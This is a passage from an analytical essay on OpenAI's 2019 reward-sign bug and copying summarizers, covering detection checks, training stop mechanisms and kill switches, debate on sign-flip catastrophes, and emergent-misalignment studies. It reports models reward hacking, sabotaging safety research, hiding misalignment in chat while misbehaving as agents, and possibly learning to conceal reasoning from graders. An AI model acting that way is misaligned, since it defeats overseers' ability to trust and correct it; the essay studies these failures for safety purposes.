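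The model wrote explicit text "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". The formula for the best policy gives an idea of what this claim requires. Suppose the reference model turns explicit in one of 100,000 continuations of a harmless prompt. For the best policy to do so 99% of the time, the gap between the scores of explicit and other continuations, divided by β, has to be about 16. At β = 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks, a gap of 2.4 standard deviations is enough. The KL divergence on that prompt would be about 11 nats, close to the target of 10 in OpenAI's published sentiment runs. The target applies to the average over all prompts, so a policy that diverged less on racier prompts could diverge more on harmless ones.

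### Were there ratings?

Ziegler and colleagues write that labelers were instructed to give "very low ratings" to explicit text. In the published method, labelers only picked the best of four continuations, so their choices did not separate the worst from the second best. The printed instructions fit that method, since they are not to choose explicit text.

An earlier version of the project asked for scores from 1 to 10, so the bug may date from that period, although "ratings" may just be loose wording. A single score of 1 would have immediately placed an explicit continuation among the worst, whereas picking the best of four identifies the worst text only after many comparisons. But a labeler could also have given a 1 to a very bleak scene. If bleak and explicit text had tied for the lowest score, the reversed reward would not have favoured one over the other. So if the bug dates from the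 ratings period, the labelers probably kept their lowest scores for explicit text.

### A fixed reward or a moving one

OpenAI's account also leaves out whether the faulty run collected data offline or online. The model could have ended up writing explicit text either way, but the process would have differed.

In an offline run, the reward model never changes, and it was trained only on the reference model's text, in which explicit passages are presumably rare. If one continuation in 200 were explicit, 5,000 comparisons would include about 100 of them. Training then moves the policy towards the low end of a fixed scale. If the reward model mistakenly gives harmless text a low score, nothing corrects it, so the policy could drift towards that text too.

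In an online run, the labelers' judgments keep feeding back into training:

1. The policy writes some explicit continuations, and labelers reject them.
2. The reward model, refitted on all the labels so far, scores such text lower.
3. The reversed objective turns the lower score into a higher reward, and the policy writes more of it.

Online collection normally corrects the reward model's mistakes. If the policy produces bad text that the reward model overrates, labelers reject it and the next refit lowers its score. The same correction happens under a reversed objective. If the policy produces decent text that the reward model underrates, labelers choose it, its score rises, and training then steers the policy away from it. Online labels would therefore have pushed the faulty policy towards text that people actually disliked, and more honest and careful labeling would have pushed it there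 faster.

This process weakens once the policy writes almost nothing but explicit text. A labeler who sees four explicit continuations still has to pick one, and the choice shows only which is least offensive, not how explicit text compares with ordinary text, because the loss depends only on the differences between the four scores. If anything, such comparisons would teach the reward model to tell mild passages from extreme ones, and the reversed objective would then push the policy towards the extreme.

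OpenAI's validation batches would have supplied the missing comparison between ordinary and explicit text. Throughout training, the team collected sets of four continuations at a constant rate, two from the reference model and two from the current policy. Because it used the labels only to evaluate the current policy, it then added them to the reward model's training data. In the faulty run, a typical set would have paired two ordinary continuations with two explicit ones, and labelers would have rejected the explicit pair nearly every time. If the reward model already scored explicit text 4 points below ordinary text, it would give a combined probability of 1.8% to labelers preferring either explicit continuation, so each further rejection would widen the gap a little more.

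The limited evidence points to an online run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a labeler could have stopped the training, which makes sense only if labelers were reading the policy's output while it trained. In an offline run, labelers would have seen only the reference model's text, unless OpenAI also sent out validation batches. Ziegler and colleagues also write that they initially believed online collection would be crucial, so an early run was more likely to use it.

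### Why the run finished

The authors were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run ended. The model had "quickly" learned to write only explicit text, so a large part of the training probably reinforced that behavior.

If the run was online, the labelers were awake and reading the output, but the system the paper describes gave them no way to report it. OpenAI's software sent Scale AI a prompt with four continuations and got back the number of the one the labeler chose. A labeler could pick the least explicit of four explicit passages, and the software would record this as an ordinary answer. The instructions told labelers what to do about explicit content, which may also have made the material seem less alarming. A freelancer answering a share of the queries could easily have assumed that somebody at OpenAI expected it.

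Scale AI's quality checks would not have helped either, because they tested the labelers and not the model, and a labeler who rejected explicit text every time was doing the job well.

Training paused automatically only when labelers fell behind schedule. If they had all stopped work in disgust, the run would have stalled, but it continued as long as they kept answering.

### The Andon cord

Ziegler and colleagues write that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the outcome by letting any labeler stop a problematic training run.

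In Toyota's factories, the cord hung along the assembly line within reach of the workers. Anyone who noticed a defect could pull it without knowing the cause or asking permission. This lit a signal and called a team leader. If the two of them couldn't fix the problem before the car reached the end of that section, the line stopped.

For OpenAI, the equivalent would have been a button in the labeling interface that paused the run and alerted a researcher. Freelance labelers might press it by mistake, so the system could wait until several people had pressed it within a few minutes. A false alarm would do little harm, because a paused run can resume from its saved state. At worst the computers would sit idle until morning, which is better than training an unusable model all night. Labelers would also need paid time to report a problem, since someone who earns more by answering quickly has a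 reason to ignore the button.

The cord works only for faults that labelers recognise. It would have done nothing about the summarizers, because the labelers liked the copied sentences.

The cord also fits poorly with the paper's other main recommendation, to collect labels in batches. Labelers read nothing while the policy trains between batches, so they can't pull a cord. The first batch after the faulty run would still have exposed the error, but that run would have been wasted.

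### Cheaper checks

Several simple checks could have caught the sign error without any help from labelers.

- **Test the arithmetic after a refactor.** Raising the reward model's score should raise the modified reward, and making the text likelier under the policy than under the reference model should lower it. A test of this kind takes minutes to write and would catch both flips if they were in the reward calculation. It would miss a sign lost later, when the code turns the reward into a loss.
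- **Run the mock task.** A short run of the mock sentiment task with the small GPT-2 should make the classifier's score rise. If the mock task shared the faulty code, the score would have fallen, wherever the sign had gone missing.
- **Watch the validation comparisons.** At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so its text should win about half of them. Under the bug its win rate would have dropped towards zero. If the two models were really equal, the policy would lose 20 comparisons in a row about once in a million times. Twenty labels would therefore have been enough for an alarm.
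- **Read some samples.** The finished model wrote explicit text after every kind of prompt, so a dozen continuations would have revealed the problem to anyone who looked.

The first two checks happen before a long run starts, so they don't require anyone to be awake during it. The validation comparisons would have helped overnight only if a program had monitored them and paused the run automatically. OpenAI had the data to do this if the run was online, but Ziegler and colleagues mention no threshold that would have triggered a pause.

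### Errors and stopping rules in 2026

Reward errors still get into the training of much larger models, and can be harder to see. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had accidentally been given access to its recent models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, during some of their reinforcement learning. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what it contains, a model may learn to leave out anything that would count against it.

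Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assessed OpenAI's evidence from outside the company. OpenAI had argued that the graders' access to the model's reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave. It had also found that a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behavior stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It added that in a more serious case, researchers might miss evidence of misalignment, and the problem might spread to later models trained partly on the first one's output.

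The 2019 bug and this one were both mistakes in the system around the reward, not in the instructions. Reading samples would have exposed the sign error at once, but probably not the grading error, because the text looked normal. Only a check on what the graders received could reliably find the grading error.

OpenAI has since published rules about when training has to stop, following a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had rebuilt the 2019 method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

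In 2019 the run continued unless a researcher intervened, and the researchers were asleep. The guidelines address this with a monitoring system that sends priority alerts to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

People can stop a run too. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This gives more people the power to stop training than in 2019, but they are executives, whereas the Andon cord gives that power to whoever is closest to the fault.

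Some of the guidelines deal with the reward. OpenAI wants AI agents and human reviewers to look for faults in the training data, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. That restriction would prevent the mistake that Redwood Research reviewed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting them into practice.

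In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can enforce a decision to stop a research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that connects every research job that generates model output, including sampling during training. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID, and any job that runs AI agents must have an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model first checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the request fails. Output stops within 35 seconds of the decision, and the delay occurs because the system stores recent approvals to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

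OpenAI put the stopping mechanism outside the researchers' code because that code is scattered across many projects and changes often. The 2019 refactor shows why this is sensible, since a bug in a training program could also disable a stop button built into that program. Such a bug is much less likely to affect a separate service that controls access to the model. A run like the one in 2019, which needed two million continuations from the policy, could not have continued without that access.

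A person or system still has to decide to stop the model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) says the order comes from "a person or monitoring system" but doesn't specify whether that includes the people who label data. OpenAI built its monitors to catch misaligned behavior, such as agents breaking out of their test environments, so they might not react to a language model that had started writing explicit fiction.

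OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before public release.

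## Would the same error be dangerous in a more capable system?

GPT-2 could only write text, so the 2019 bug did no lasting harm. In 2020 it started a debate about what the same mistake would do in a system able to act on the world. The debate took place on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. A user called Anirandis posted a question titled "Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug?" A hyperexistential catastrophe is an outcome worse than human extinction, such as a system that keeps people alive to make them suffer.

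An AI built to promote human welfare needs some measure of welfare, and any sensible measure would score mass suffering below extinction. The worry is that a bug could reverse the sign of that measure, so that the system would pursue the outcome its designers most wanted to avoid. This differs from the more familiar worry about badly specified goals, which LessWrong users call "paperclipping" after a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. That machine kills people as a side effect, while a reversed system would have a reason to keep them alive to suffer.

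This can happen only if the objective describes human values well, the reversal leaves the rest of the system working, and nobody notices in time.

### How much does the objective have to know?

One commenter argued that an AI with a reversed reward would aim for the worst outcome for humans only if it had a correct description of what humans value. Without one, it would use people as fuel and building material. The worst outcome would require nearly everything about the system to be right except for one bit, and the commenter put the chance of that near zero.

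The formula for the best policy shows this too. If the reward model gives some kind of text a score of 0, the factor exp(r/β) stays at 1 when the sign is reversed, so a reversed system can pursue only the harms that its objective already describes.

The 2019 run shows that the description can be quite crude, though. A reward model trained on thousands of human choices, with no general theory of human values, was enough to make GPT-2 write text that people rejected. But the text was bad only in the one respect that OpenAI's instructions had singled out, which is far from the worst outcome for humanity.

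### Which sign gets reversed?

Dach, a LessWrong user, raised a more technical objection to the second premise in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*. Dach argued that a large AI system would contain many signs, and that reversing most of them would break it or turn it into a paperclipper.

Dach's example was software that ranks comments on a forum. If a bug reverses the order of the list, the worst-rated comments appear at the top, which corresponds to the catastrophe. If the bug instead makes each upvote lower a comment's score, comments that nobody has voted on appear at the top, which is merely odd. Dach also noted that designers often give learning systems a bonus for trying new strategies. Reversing that bonus would produce a system that avoids anything new, probably including ways of repairing itself or resisting shutdown.

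Anirandis replied that the GPT-2 bug had reversed the objective while the model went on learning effectively. Dach accepted that a system with a reversed goal would pursue it about as intelligently as before. So they disagreed about how often an error would reverse a system's goal and leave it capable, and OpenAI's account offers evidence for both sides. The researchers expected a reversed reward to produce incoherent text, which suggests that they considered coherent text an unusual result. But it happened anyway, and deleting a single minus sign from a loss could have caused it.

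### Would anyone notice in time?

In the best-known reply in the thread, a commenter put the chance of disaster at under one in a million. The commenter had made this mistake many times and found that the system usually just failed to learn. If it did learn something bad, the commenter wrote, people would turn it off before it had learned enough to stop them. The commenter gave no lower figure mainly because of a general distrust of tiny probabilities.

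Another participant also gave an estimate near one in a million, but based it on the fact that the error had already happened at least once, in an important system at a major AI company. More care in future would probably reduce the chance by only a factor of ten or so.

These two people were estimating different things. The first figure is an estimate of how likely the system would be to kill everyone before anybody noticed, assuming a sign error had occurred. The 2019 bug is evidence of how often sign errors occur, which does not affect that estimate. But the faulty run also finished before anybody noticed, which is relevant to it.

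The first figure also applied to a system that starts out knowing nothing, whereas GPT-2 had already learned to write from Internet text before OpenAI trained it with the reward. This helps to explain why it did not fail to learn. Developers still train their most capable models in that order, building general ability first and using rewards afterwards. The reply also considered a system that already knows a great deal about the world and then receives a goal written as a program, which it follows literally. The commenter thought a sign error was possible there, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Fine-tuning a pretrained model falls between the two cases.

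Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has expressed similar doubts about the second case. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him, and its notes, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, report his view that splitting an AI into an objective and a model of the world is probably a poor way to think about future systems. He also expects AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to correct problems as they appear.

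Whether a system learns its abilities before its goal affects whether it could hide the effects of a reversed reward. Anirandis raised the possibility that such a system might behave well until its release, and reported agreeing with Shah that this was plausible only if the system was already clever enough to think of it. Someone replied in the original thread that deception takes skills, which take time to train, so researchers would see the bad behavior first. This argument holds for a system that learns its abilities and its goal together, but it is weaker for one that already has the abilities when training with the reversed reward begins.

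Others doubted that ordinary checks would be enough. "Many entities have sanity-checking tools. They fail", one wrote, and said the same of careful developers and automated tests. That person also worried about speed, recalling that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had trained in about two hours. This was only roughly right, since DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook the leading program after two hours at shogi and four at chess, but either could happen overnight. Another commenter pointed out that computers are too expensive to leave idle overnight, so training would continue while the researchers slept. Anirandis replied that such an important system would surely have people watching it around the clock. OpenAI has since written an automatic pause into its training rules for times when nobody is watching.

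Anirandis came to think that a sign error was more likely to cause harm after release. Gwern, a writer on AI and a regular contributor to the site, gave the example of a programmer who changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating every program that reads it. A system that is still learning from its users would then start working against its target, and checks made before release would not catch this. But another commenter expected the serious risks to begin during training, when a system learns most and has the most computing power.

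People in the thread never agreed on whether a one-in-a-million chance deserves attention. The skeptical side compared it to a threat from a mugger who claims to be God, which nobody should pay to avoid even if they can't put its probability at exactly zero. The other side replied that the remedy would take little effort, perhaps an extra hour reading the code. The skeptical side answered that the people worried about the bug would not be the ones writing the code. They would have to persuade machine-learning researchers, who might conclude that concerns about AI risk were crazy, and that could do more harm than the bug.

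### Objectives that are safe to reverse

Some people have tried to remove the danger at its source by designing objectives whose reversal would not be the worst case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had proposed one before the thread began, under the name "separation from hyperexistential risk". The designers add a second term to the objective:

$$U = V + W$$

V measures human values, and W is a large penalty for something nobody wants, such as a particular kind of useless object. A working system avoids making the objects and gives up almost nothing by doing so. If a bug reverses U, the system fills the world with the objects. That would be a disaster, but the system would gain more from making the objects than from making people suffer.

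Anirandis noticed a gap in this scheme: the bug might reverse V and leave W alone. The invented numbers below show the difference.

| Outcome | V | W | Correct: V + W | All reversed: −V − W | Only V reversed: −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | **100** | −100 | −100 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mass suffering | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | **100** |
| World full of useless objects | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | **1,000** | −1,000 |

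*The highest score in each of the last three columns is in bold.*

The 2019 bug had the pattern in the last column, so a safeguard added outside the reward model's score would not have worked.

Anirandis suggested teaching the penalty to the reward model itself, so that a single flip would reverse both. Something close to this happened at OpenAI by accident, when the rule against explicit text drew the reversed model away from gloomy prose. Had the instructions singled out something harmless, such as weather reports, as the worst possible continuation, the reversed model might have written weather reports. (It would have needed to see enough of them in training for the reward model to learn the rule.)

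Dach thought it dangerous for a powerful system's objective to include anything unrelated to human values. If the objective penalized useless objects heavily enough, the system might use resources to prevent them when it should have used those resources to help people. Anirandis thought it would not be hard to limit the resources used this way.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested a different safeguard, which Anirandis quoted in the discussion. The system maximises the product XV, where V can only be between 0 and 1, and X is some trivial feature of the world that the system can easily set to 1 or −1. It gets the highest possible product, 1, by setting X to 1 and making V as large as it can. If a bug makes it minimise the product instead, it gets the lowest, −1, by setting X to −1 and still making V as large as it can, so it aims for the same good world apart from X.

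The device would carry over easily to the sentiment task. Let X be 1 if a continuation has an even number of words and −1 if it has an odd number. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), maps the reward model's score r to a value between 0 and 1, so a happy text with a score of 2 gets 0.88 and an explicit one with a score of −4 gets 0.02. The reward is X times this value. If a bug reverses the reward's sign, the best policy writes happy continuations with an odd number of words. If about half of all continuations have an odd number, writing only those adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the KL divergence.

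But the protection depends on where the sign error occurs. If the code reverses r before squeezing it, the happy text gets 0.12 and the explicit text 0.98, and the policy writes explicit text with an even number of words. The same happens if the reward model learns its preferences backwards, as it would if trained with the loss formula misprinted in the 2019 paper. Armstrong's device protects against a reversed goal, but not against reversed information about what is good.

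Dach mentioned a simpler option, an objective that gives extinction the lowest possible score. Anything worse would then score the same, so a reversed system would have no reason to prefer it to extinction. But a correctly working system would also treat the two as equally bad, and would make no effort to prevent suffering if extinction were the only alternative.

### A drug-discovery model turned around on purpose

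In 2022 a small drug-discovery company deliberately reversed part of its software's objective to see how easily the software could be misused (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*). The software normally rewards molecules for predicted biological activity and penalises them for predicted toxicity, and the researchers made it reward both. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the results are only predictions. This is good evidence for the second premise, because a model accurate enough to steer the search away from toxic molecules steered it towards them equally well once the sign of one term changed. But the test relied on people who knew which kind of activity to aim for and who were watching the results.

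### What happens when training rewards wrong answers

The participants in the 2020 debate had one example to argue about. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately trained much more capable models on bad behavior and found that it often spreads well beyond the training task.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, did this with examples instead of rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering harmful advice. The original model never did. The misalignment also did not appear in a control experiment that used the same code but had the users ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

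*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the 2019 error. The OpenAI team trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave high scores to incorrect answers, which is in effect a reversed reward. The model also became misaligned on unrelated questions, and more so without prior safety training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as playing a "bad boy persona".

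The researchers also examined GPT-4o after similar fine-tuning on bad examples. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters in its training text. Strengthening this pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. This gives the first premise support it lacked in 2020. The grader's criteria covered only wrong answers, yet the model behaved as if it had been asked to be bad in general, because pretraining had already taught it what bad characters are like. A reversed objective may not need to contain a good description of human values if the model already has one.

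However, the misalignment spreads only partially. Even on the questions that Betley and colleagues selected, about four in five answers were not misaligned, and a system seeking the worst possible outcome would not behave like that. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples could restore its good behavior.

The misbehavior also doesn't depend on the model losing its other abilities. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, fewer than the GPT-2 that OpenAI used in 2019, though the newer model had learned from far more text.

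The same group later kept the misbehavior narrow with a penalty much like the one in OpenAI's 2019 method. They trained a model to give bad medical advice while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model on questions about other subjects. Without that penalty, training led to general misalignment more easily. OpenAI's 2019 penalty applied only to continuations of the training prompts, so it did not control how the model answered anything else. Nobody reported testing the faulty GPT-2 on other tasks.

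A grader can also be wrong without being reversed. Many developers reward a model for code that passes tests, and a model can sometimes pass them by cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behavior worsened on tests unrelated to cheating at code. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

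This study gives some support to the premise that people might not notice. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, so someone checking it by chatting would have been reassured. But much of the misalignment remained when the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The GPT-2 bug was obvious to anyone who read a page of output.

When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This fits the classroom control in the insecure-code experiment. What a model learns from a bad reward seems to depend on whether the rewarded behavior goes against its instructions. If so, a sign error is a bad case, because the model is still asked for good answers but rewarded for bad ones, and it isn't told that bad answers are acceptable because nobody knows about the bug.

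### How the premises stand

The second premise was the least accurate part of the skeptics' argument in 2020. A reversed or wrong reward can leave a model fluent and competent, and researchers can now produce this result deliberately. Many sign errors would still break a system, however.

The first premise now seems more plausible than it did then, because a capable model already has a concept of bad behavior when fine-tuning starts. But the models produced in experiments so far misbehave some of the time, and none seeks out the worst outcome for people. No experiment yet supports the step from "often malicious" to "worse than extinction".

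The third premise depends most on the people in charge. Anyone who tests the code or reads the output can easily find a sign error in a reward. The 2019 researchers did neither until the run had finished, and the coding study suggests that reading a few conversations would not be enough to find such an error in an agent. The one-in-a-million estimate was based on a system that learns from scratch and fails visibly. Neither condition is safe to assume for a pretrained agent, and no experiment has produced a better estimate.

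## What kind of failure was each episode?

Both models did something OpenAI didn't want, but the mistakes came at different points between what the researchers intended and what the model learned.

| Step | Copied summaries | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI wanted | Accurate summaries that cover the main points | Cheerful, coherent prose |
| Instructions to labelers | Asked for this, but named invented facts as the main fault | Asked for this, and ruled out explicit text |
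| Labelers' choices | **Favoured copies, even over human-written summaries** | Roughly followed the instructions |
| Reward model | Learned the labelers' choices | Learned the labelers' choices |
| Objective in the code | Matched the paper's formula | **Reversed the score but kept the penalty** |
| Trained policy | Copied whole sentences | Wrote explicit text |

*The break in each case is in bold.*

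Ziegler and colleagues locate the summarization failure where the table does, in a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labelers evaluated. The instructions contributed by giving labelers no reason to mark a summary down for copying. On news articles, the mismatch was probably smaller than the researchers thought, since many of the human-written highlights were poor.

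In the sentiment task, the explicit text is evidence that the earlier steps worked. Labelers were told to reject such text, and optimizing the reversed reward is unlikely to have produced it so reliably unless the reward model had learned to give it low scores.

### Wrong objectives and wrong goals

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a training reward as misspecified when it ranks the possible outputs differently from how the designers would rank them if they could judge them all.

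Suppose the designers would rank four summaries of a post like this, from best to worst, as a good rewording, a copy of the main points, a copy of the opening, and a false rewording. Labelers who favor copying would move the good rewording down to third place. They would still agree with the designers on four of the six pairs of summaries, including every pair that contains the false one. A reversed reward would get all six pairs wrong.

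Researchers also call this outer misalignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment in 2019. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what people want, and inner alignment is the match between the training objective and any objective the trained model pursues.

Goal misgeneralization is an inner failure. The reward is correct throughout training, but the model learns a different goal that earns the same reward, and the difference shows only when conditions change. For example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can happen whenever the true goal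 is correlated with something else.

Neither 2019 episode fits that description. The copying appeared on the same kinds of posts and articles that OpenAI had used in training, and the explicit text appeared during training itself. Both behaviors earned a high reward under the objective the code was using. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) write in *Alignment of Language Agents* that an agent with a badly specified objective usually "just does whatever the misspecified objective rewards it for".

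Both episodes can be explained without assuming that the models had goals of their own. This doesn't prove that they had none, because OpenAI reported no tests in which such goals would have led to behavior different from what the reward favored.

### Is a coding slip a misspecification?

Kenton and colleagues' definition of misspecification covers the sign error. They treat misspecification as the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented, and they list bugs among the reasons a reward function may be wrong. This usage is reasonable, since PPO trained the model on the numbers the code produced, and the correct formula in the paper had no effect on the run.

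The objection to calling the reversed reward a misspecification is that OpenAI had specified the right objective but failed to implement it correctly. If any bug that changes the reward counts as misspecification, the term covers both a missing minus sign and the very hard problem of saying what makes a summary good. A programmer can fix the sign in a minute once someone has found it, whereas OpenAI had to rebuild its labeling process to bring labelers closer to the researchers' standard.

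Wang and colleagues' theory of reward hacking shows the difference well. They use the term to mean raising the measured reward while making the real result worse, and they argue that it happens because training reduces complicated human values to a single score. Some outputs that people would value differently get the same score, and optimization then moves the model towards whichever is easiest to produce.

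This describes the copying quite well, because a labeler's choice of one summary out of four combined accuracy, coverage and ease of checking in a single answer. It doesn't describe the sign error, because reversing a score loses no information, and reversing it again recovers the original. If the reward model had been perfect, a text with a true value of r would have received a reward of −r in the faulty run, an error of 2r. The best and worst texts would have had the largest errors, and a neutral text with a score of 0 would have had none.

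The reversed reward is probably best described as a misspecified reward caused by an implementation error. "Misspecified" describes the objective the model was trained on, and "implementation error" points developers to the source of the problem.

### Was copying a stand-in for accuracy?

It is harder to tell whether the summarizers were rewarded for accuracy and learned to copy because copying usually produced accurate summaries. This could have happened at three points, and it would count as goal misgeneralization at only one of them.

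Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the labelers may have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, their labels differed from what the researchers intended, as in the table above.

Alternatively, the labelers may have judged accuracy carefully, and the reward model may have learned to reward copied sentences because those were usually the accurate ones. Casper and colleagues list this as a separate problem, since a reward model can learn the wrong feature even from correct labels. The labelers' preferences count against this as the main explanation. If the reward model had rewarded copying much more than the labelers did, the labelers should have disliked a model that copied nearly everything. But they preferred it to the zero-shot, supervised and combined models, which reworded far more, and to the human-written summaries.

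That evidence is incomplete because, during training, labelers only compared outputs of OpenAI's models with one another, and by the end most of the news summaries were copies. The reward model's training data would have included few accurate rewordings to compare with the copies.

The researchers could easily have tested the reward model directly by changing one name in a copied sentence, making it false, and checking whether the model scored it below a true rewording. Stiennon and colleagues ran tests of this general kind in 2020. Their reward models could detect when a summary had switched the roles of the people in a story, and they were sensitive to the order of its sentences. This shows that those models had learned more than which words a summary shared with its source, but it isn't evidence about the 2019 models.

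The last possibility is that the reward model scored accuracy correctly and the policy picked up copying as a habit. Some sentences are misleading out of context, like the made-up example that the model copied from a post about voting machines. If the reward model gave such copies low scores and the policy kept producing them on an unfamiliar kind of text, this would be goal misgeneralization, because the policy would have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Ziegler and colleagues don't report a test like this. Their check on useless openings comes closest, but the zero-shot model skipped those too.

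One could also blame OpenAI's model of the labelers rather than the labelers themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has a section on misspecified models of human feedback, meaning wrong assumptions about how people arrive at their answers. OpenAI's loss assumes that a labeler picks each summary with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The score measures quality only if labelers choose by quality, with some random error. If they choose by ease of checking, the reward model can fit their choices perfectly and still be wrong about quality.

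According to the survey, one theoretical study found that this kind of assumption is robust to quite a range of errors when a system infers what people want from their behavior. It is unlikely to be robust to a shared shortcut, because the shortcut changes which summary ranks highest.

### Would more labels have helped?

More labels of the same kind would not have stopped the copying. Suppose copies win 58% of comparisons because some labelers use the shortcut. With 100 comparisons, copies have about a 6.5% chance of tying or losing overall by luck. With 10,000, that chance is practically zero, so the extra labels only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

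Ziegler and colleagues accepted that averaging more labels would not solve every problem with an ambiguous task. They suggested asking labelers for something else, such as a correction or a written description of what is wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about a summary's worst fault but agree that the faults they each named are real, which makes careless work easier to spot. A labeler who had to criticise a copied opening might also have noticed what it left out.

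DeepMind (2020) is more optimistic about extra feedback. In its post on specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose, it says more feedback can correct a model that exploits errors in its reward model. That works when people can recognise the exploit, but in the summarization task, most of the new feedback would have come from people who liked the copies.

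With the reward reversed, more labels would have made the output worse, because they would have trained the model more accurately to produce text that people disliked.

### Would a stronger optimizer have made it worse?

The formula for the best policy gives a fairly exact answer. Let s be the score that the code rewards and q the true quality of a text. Lowering β raises 1/β, which gives the score more weight against the reference model, and the average quality of the best policy's output then changes at this rate:

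$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(q, s)$$

If the higher-scoring texts among those the policy currently writes also tend to be better, the covariance is positive and optimization improves quality. When the covariance is negative, further optimization makes the output worse.

In the sentiment run, s was −r. If r measured quality perfectly, the covariance would be minus the variance of r, which is never positive. The reversed reward would therefore make the output worse from the first step.

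In the summarization case, by contrast, most of the zero-shot model's summaries contained false statements, so rewarding copying also rewarded accuracy. In the invented example below, the reference model writes false summaries 80% of the time, good rewordings 12% and copies 8%. Their true quality is 0, 2 and 1, but the labelers score them 0, 1 and 2. The last column uses the neutral, happy, explicit and gibberish texts from the earlier toy example of the sign error.

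| β | Share of copies | Average quality of summaries | Average quality with reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.72 | −2.35 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 1.05 | −3.99 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | −4.00 |

*Illustrative figures. The two quality columns use different scales.*

Training on the labelers' scores makes the summaries much better at first. Past a certain point, the policy starts replacing its remaining good rewordings with copies, and average quality drops slightly before settling at 1. The average never reaches the quality of a good rewording, but it stays well above where it started. OpenAI's accuracy check found that preference training made accurate summaries much more common, which fits the early improvement.

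Real optimization can also go further wrong than this formula allows, because strong optimization can lead the policy to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A stronger optimizer also differs from a more capable model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. The copying may be a partial exception, because a model that can reword accurately has less need to copy. But it would still have had an incentive to copy as long as labelers preferred copies to good rewordings.

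### Would the measurements have shown it?

Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, and a team that looked only at this figure could have announced a summarizer better than people. Casper and colleagues explain why such figures mislead. Developers usually test a reward model by asking whether people approve of the resulting policy, but they also trained the reward model on human approval, so any mistake in the training judgments is likely to reappear in the test.

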